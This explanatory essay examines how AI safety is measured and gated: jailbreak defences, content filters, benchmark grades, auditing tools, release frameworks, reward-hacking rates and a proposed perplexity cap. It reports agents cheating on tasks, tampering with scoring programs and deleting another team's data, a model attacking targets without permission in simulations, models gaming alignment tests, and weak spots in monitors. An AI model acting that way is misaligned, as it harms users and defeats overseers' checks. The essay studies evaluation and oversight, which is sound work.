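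If the model's internal state leaves the region while it is writing, SaP moves the state back with as small a change as possible. Chen and colleagues tested this against nine methods of tricking models into harmful replies. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B, while scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. However, Ministral-8B's replies became incoherent under many attacks, so some of the blocked attacks may have produced nonsense rather than a refusal.

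Adding facets improved accuracy only up to a point. On 14 categories of harmful text, Ministral-8B's average accuracy rose from 76.8% with one facet to 82.5% with 40, and many facets were rarely active. A single facet therefore accounted for most of the accuracy in recognising harm. An ordinary neural network of similar size was more accurate at separating safe from unsafe examples in the attack data, but gave weaker protection when Chen and colleagues used it to steer the model. A classifier that judges existing text accurately may therefore not be good at correcting new text.

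SaP offers no proof that its region excludes every unsafe answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the available theory relies on assumptions that are hard to check. The relevant dimension in such theory is the number of internal features, not the number of safety scores. Llama2-7B has 4,096 features at each layer. Pabbaraju's bound gives about four million labelled examples for a 1% error rate with a single half-space over that many features, while the dataset of harmful text has about 330,000.

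## How deployed systems turn many scores into one decision

SaP learns its safe region from labels, but most deployed systems use rules people write. The simplest such system is a safety filter, a small model that reads each prompt and reply so that a chatbot's operator can block any it labels unsafe.

### Filters with two and three levels

Meta's Llama Guard models classify content as safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, then list the categories of harm involved. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, has 14 categories, such as violent crimes, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. Content is safe only if it avoids all of them, so the written rule is conjunctive. However, the model writes its verdict before it names any category, so the categories describe the decision but don't produce it. Similarly, a panel can avoid the doctrinal paradox by voting only on the final verdict. An operator who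 wants a graded score can use the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe" and choose a threshold.

Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, adds a level between safe and unsafe called "controversial" for content that is harmful only in some contexts or under some policies. The operator decides whether such content passes. Public test sets differ in what they label unsafe, so the Qwen team reports accuracy twice, once counting controversial content as safe and once counting it as unsafe.

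An operator could also make this choice for each category, for instance by blocking controversial messages about self-harm but allowing those about politics. Qwen3Guard has nine categories for prompts, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible policies. A tester can still check each category's threshold on its own, so the number of policies adds little work.

Anyone can download both filters and measure their errors, but accuracy on a test set may be a poor guide to accuracy in use. Developers usually report F1, which combines the share of flagged messages that are harmful with the share of harmful messages that the filter flags. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Its F1 is 0.94 when half the messages are harmful, but 0.15 when one in a thousand is, because about eleven of every twelve flagged messages are then harmless. People who download a filter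 also can't tell from it which threshold and categories a particular product uses.

### AILuminate's five grades

MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades whole chat systems with its AILuminate benchmark. The first full version, described in a 2025 paper, tests a system with 12,000 hidden prompts about 12 kinds of hazard. Evaluator models then mark whether each reply violates the benchmark's policy, and the share of violating replies determines the grade.

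| Grade | Share of violating replies |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

The reference rate comes from openly available models, so a system's grade can change when MLCommons replaces the reference, even if the system stays the same.

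The overall grade lets low violation rates on some hazards offset a high rate on another. Suppose the reference violates the policy on 2% of prompts for every hazard, and each hazard has 1,000 prompts. A system with 110 violations, all about self-harm, has an overall rate of 0.9% and is graded Very Good. Its self-harm rate is 11%, more than five times the reference, which is graded Poor. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, so a reader can catch this case.

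The top grade describes the sample more than the system. A system with 11 violations in 12,000 replies has a rate of 0.09% and earns an Excellent, but testers could claim with 95% confidence that its true rate is below 0.1% only if they found six or fewer. For a single hazard with 1,000 prompts, finding no violations shows only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, at the same confidence level. If the evaluators also wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 200, no system could be expected to reach Excellent.

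MLCommons has published a sample of 1,200 prompts and keeps the official ones hidden so that developers can't train on them. Outsiders can therefore try out the method but can't recompute a grade.

### Petri's scores for each behaviour

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, returns many more scores. An auditor model plays a user, simulates tools, and tries over many turns to draw out bad behaviour from the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on more than thirty behaviours, such as deceiving the user or encouraging delusions. Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, use similar audits to compare a new model's average score on each behaviour with those of earlier models. These comparisons inform Anthropic's assessment, but they don't show what average would have stopped a release.

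An average can also hide how bad the worst conversations were. If 1,000 transcripts average 1.09 for deception, ten of them may have scored 10 and the rest 1, or ninety may have scored 2 and the rest 1. Most developers would worry far more about the first case, so a system card would be more informative if it also gave the share of transcripts above a fixed score.

Because the tool is public, outsiders can run their own audits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used it to simulate cybersecurity tests and record how often a model attacked targets without permission. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt. Simulations are safe to run, but a model may behave differently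 if it recognises the test.

### Gates on release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework attaches consequences to ratings. It tracks three hazards: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards against that hazard before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) follows this plan, with a separate capability assessment for each hazard and further chapters on safeguards.

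Across hazards, the rule is conjunctive. Weak safeguards against cyberattacks remain a problem however little the model knows about biology. Within a hazard, capability and safeguards have to be judged together. In simplified form:

| Safeguards | Below High | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | release | stop | stop |
| Enough for High | release | release | stop |
| Enough for Critical | release | release | release |

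Nine cells for each of three hazards give 729 possible results, but an auditor has to examine only three pairs of scores. The hard part of the audit is deciding whether the safeguards are "enough", which the framework leaves largely to OpenAI's judgment.

Separate gates can also miss dangers that arise from a combination of abilities. A model slightly below High on both cyberattacks and self-improvement passes both gates, even if the two abilities together would let it do something that neither would alone.

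Outside tests usually cover only part of a gate. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models successfully attacked a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. But AISI disabled the cyber safeguards for the test, so the result is evidence about the models' capabilities (the table's columns) and can't show whether OpenAI's safeguards (the rows) were enough to justify releasing the models.

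Other companies' frameworks have a similar structure. Google DeepMind's, for example, defines "critical capability levels" for each hazard. The rules stated in these documents are weak evidence that a company followed them, and weaker evidence that they prevented any harm. The rules can also change. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

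Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to speak of verifying or auditing, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could check. She adds that models may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught them to game the tests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) tries to fill this gap by having evaluators inside a company test specific safety claims and publish what they find. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these evaluators examine how the company monitors its own AI agents, what permissions it gives them, and how well its models are aligned, with detailed reports at least every quarter. These are proposals, so they don't yet show whether the gates work.

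### One cheating rate from 25 scenarios

The security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and keeps their results separate. One measures *reward hacking*, here meaning that an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan publishes the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

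A very low or very high average limits what the individual scenario rates can be. GPT-6.2 Astra's average is 0.8%, so its 25 scenario rates add up to about 0.2, and it can't have cheated in more than about 20% of the runs in any scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average is 62.8%, so its scenario rates add up to 15.7. Since no rate can exceed 1, it must have cheated at least once in 16 or more scenarios.

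In between, the same average can come from very different patterns of cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both have a rate of 4.1%. A model with that rate might cheat about once in 25 runs in every scenario, or almost always in one scenario and hardly ever in the others. Someone who plans to use an agent for tasks like the ones in that scenario would need to know which.

The rate also counts every kind of cheating equally. In one case Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The rate counts this the same as tampering with a scoring program, although the damage is different.

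A buyer might therefore want to weight some scenarios more heavily. Suppose each scenario's weight stays between 1/k and k times an equal share. No model's rate can then rise or fall by more than a factor of k, so two models keep their order if the higher rate is more than k² times the lower.

| Lower rate | Higher rate | Ratio | Order certain for k below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% | 78.5 | 8.9 |
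| Claude Fable 5.2, 4.1% | Grok 4.7, 50.9% | 12.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Claude Fable 5.2, 4.1% | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 4.1% | Gemini 4 Neon, 8.0% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | GPT-6.2 Sol, 1.1% | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The large gaps remain under almost any reasonable weighting. The small ones could, in the worst case, reverse if a buyer doubled the weight of some scenarios and halved that of others. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so a buyer can recalculate the ranking with its own weights for the 11 environments.

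Sampling error is another reason to ignore small gaps. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is just outside that interval and is itself uncertain.

Weights can also matter across benchmarks. Two other benchmarks measure how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Cheating |
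|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Each model does better than the next on all three benchmarks, so every weighted sum with positive weights gives the same order. With more benchmarks, the order could depend on the weights. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

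A cheating rate also depends on the agent's surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models. When agents could see an empty record of their teammates' work, 33% cheated, compared with 94% when the record contained an accepted cheat. A rate measured on agents working alone may therefore be far too low for agents that work in teams.

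Evaluators also differ in what they count. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report defines cheating as going outside a test's permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. AISI uses an LLM monitor to detect cheating in records of the model's reasoning and actions. The monitor misses some cases, so AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. A gap between an AISI rate and a Gray Swan rate would reflect different definitions as well as different models.

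Cheating is also a small part of what users complain about. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents and uses an LLM classifier to give each report one or more labels. Only 6.0% are labelled "reward hacking", while 43.4% are labelled "overeagerness" and 17.2% "destructive actions". These shares are a poor measure of how often each behaviour occurs, because users can't report cheating they didn't notice.

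Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent developers from training on them, so outsiders can recompute the averages but can't check whether a given run was really a cheat. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that competing companies agree on limits to AI development. The limits would apply to capability rather than safety, and would determine how far a company may go before it must show it can understand and monitor its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

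Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity as a yardstick that companies could share. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. If a model reads a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A log-perplexity of 0.7 means that the model's predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Developers measure log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

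There is a good case for a single number of this kind, because it can rank any two models without anyone having to agree on weights or guess which dangerous abilities to test for. Pachocki expects new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one reaction that perplexity is a better basis for limits than computing power, because much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

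Pachocki published figures for 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. From these figures, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but a flawed basis for a limit. It misses whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists some of Kaplan's figures, with capability measured by an index called AECI:

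| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable model of the four. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, while their index rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also objects to the incentives that a limit on loss would create. A company could change its loss figure by setting up training or formatting the test differently. The limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

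In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%). If this carried over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress. That is a serious weakness if the aim is to stop at a given level of capability, but less so if it is to gain time.

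Log-perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the logarithms in the formula add up to −900 for both. If one model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.90. If the other splits it into 1,300, its log-perplexity is 0.69, which is inside the range that Pachocki singles out. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the companies would also have to test on the same text. For now, according to oaoage, only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

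The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, since Pachocki proposes limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan wants to add measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. The companies would still need a rule for combining such measures. If they agreed to stop as soon as any one measure reached its limit, an inspector could check each limit separately, and a company couldn't make up for crossing one limit by staying well below another.
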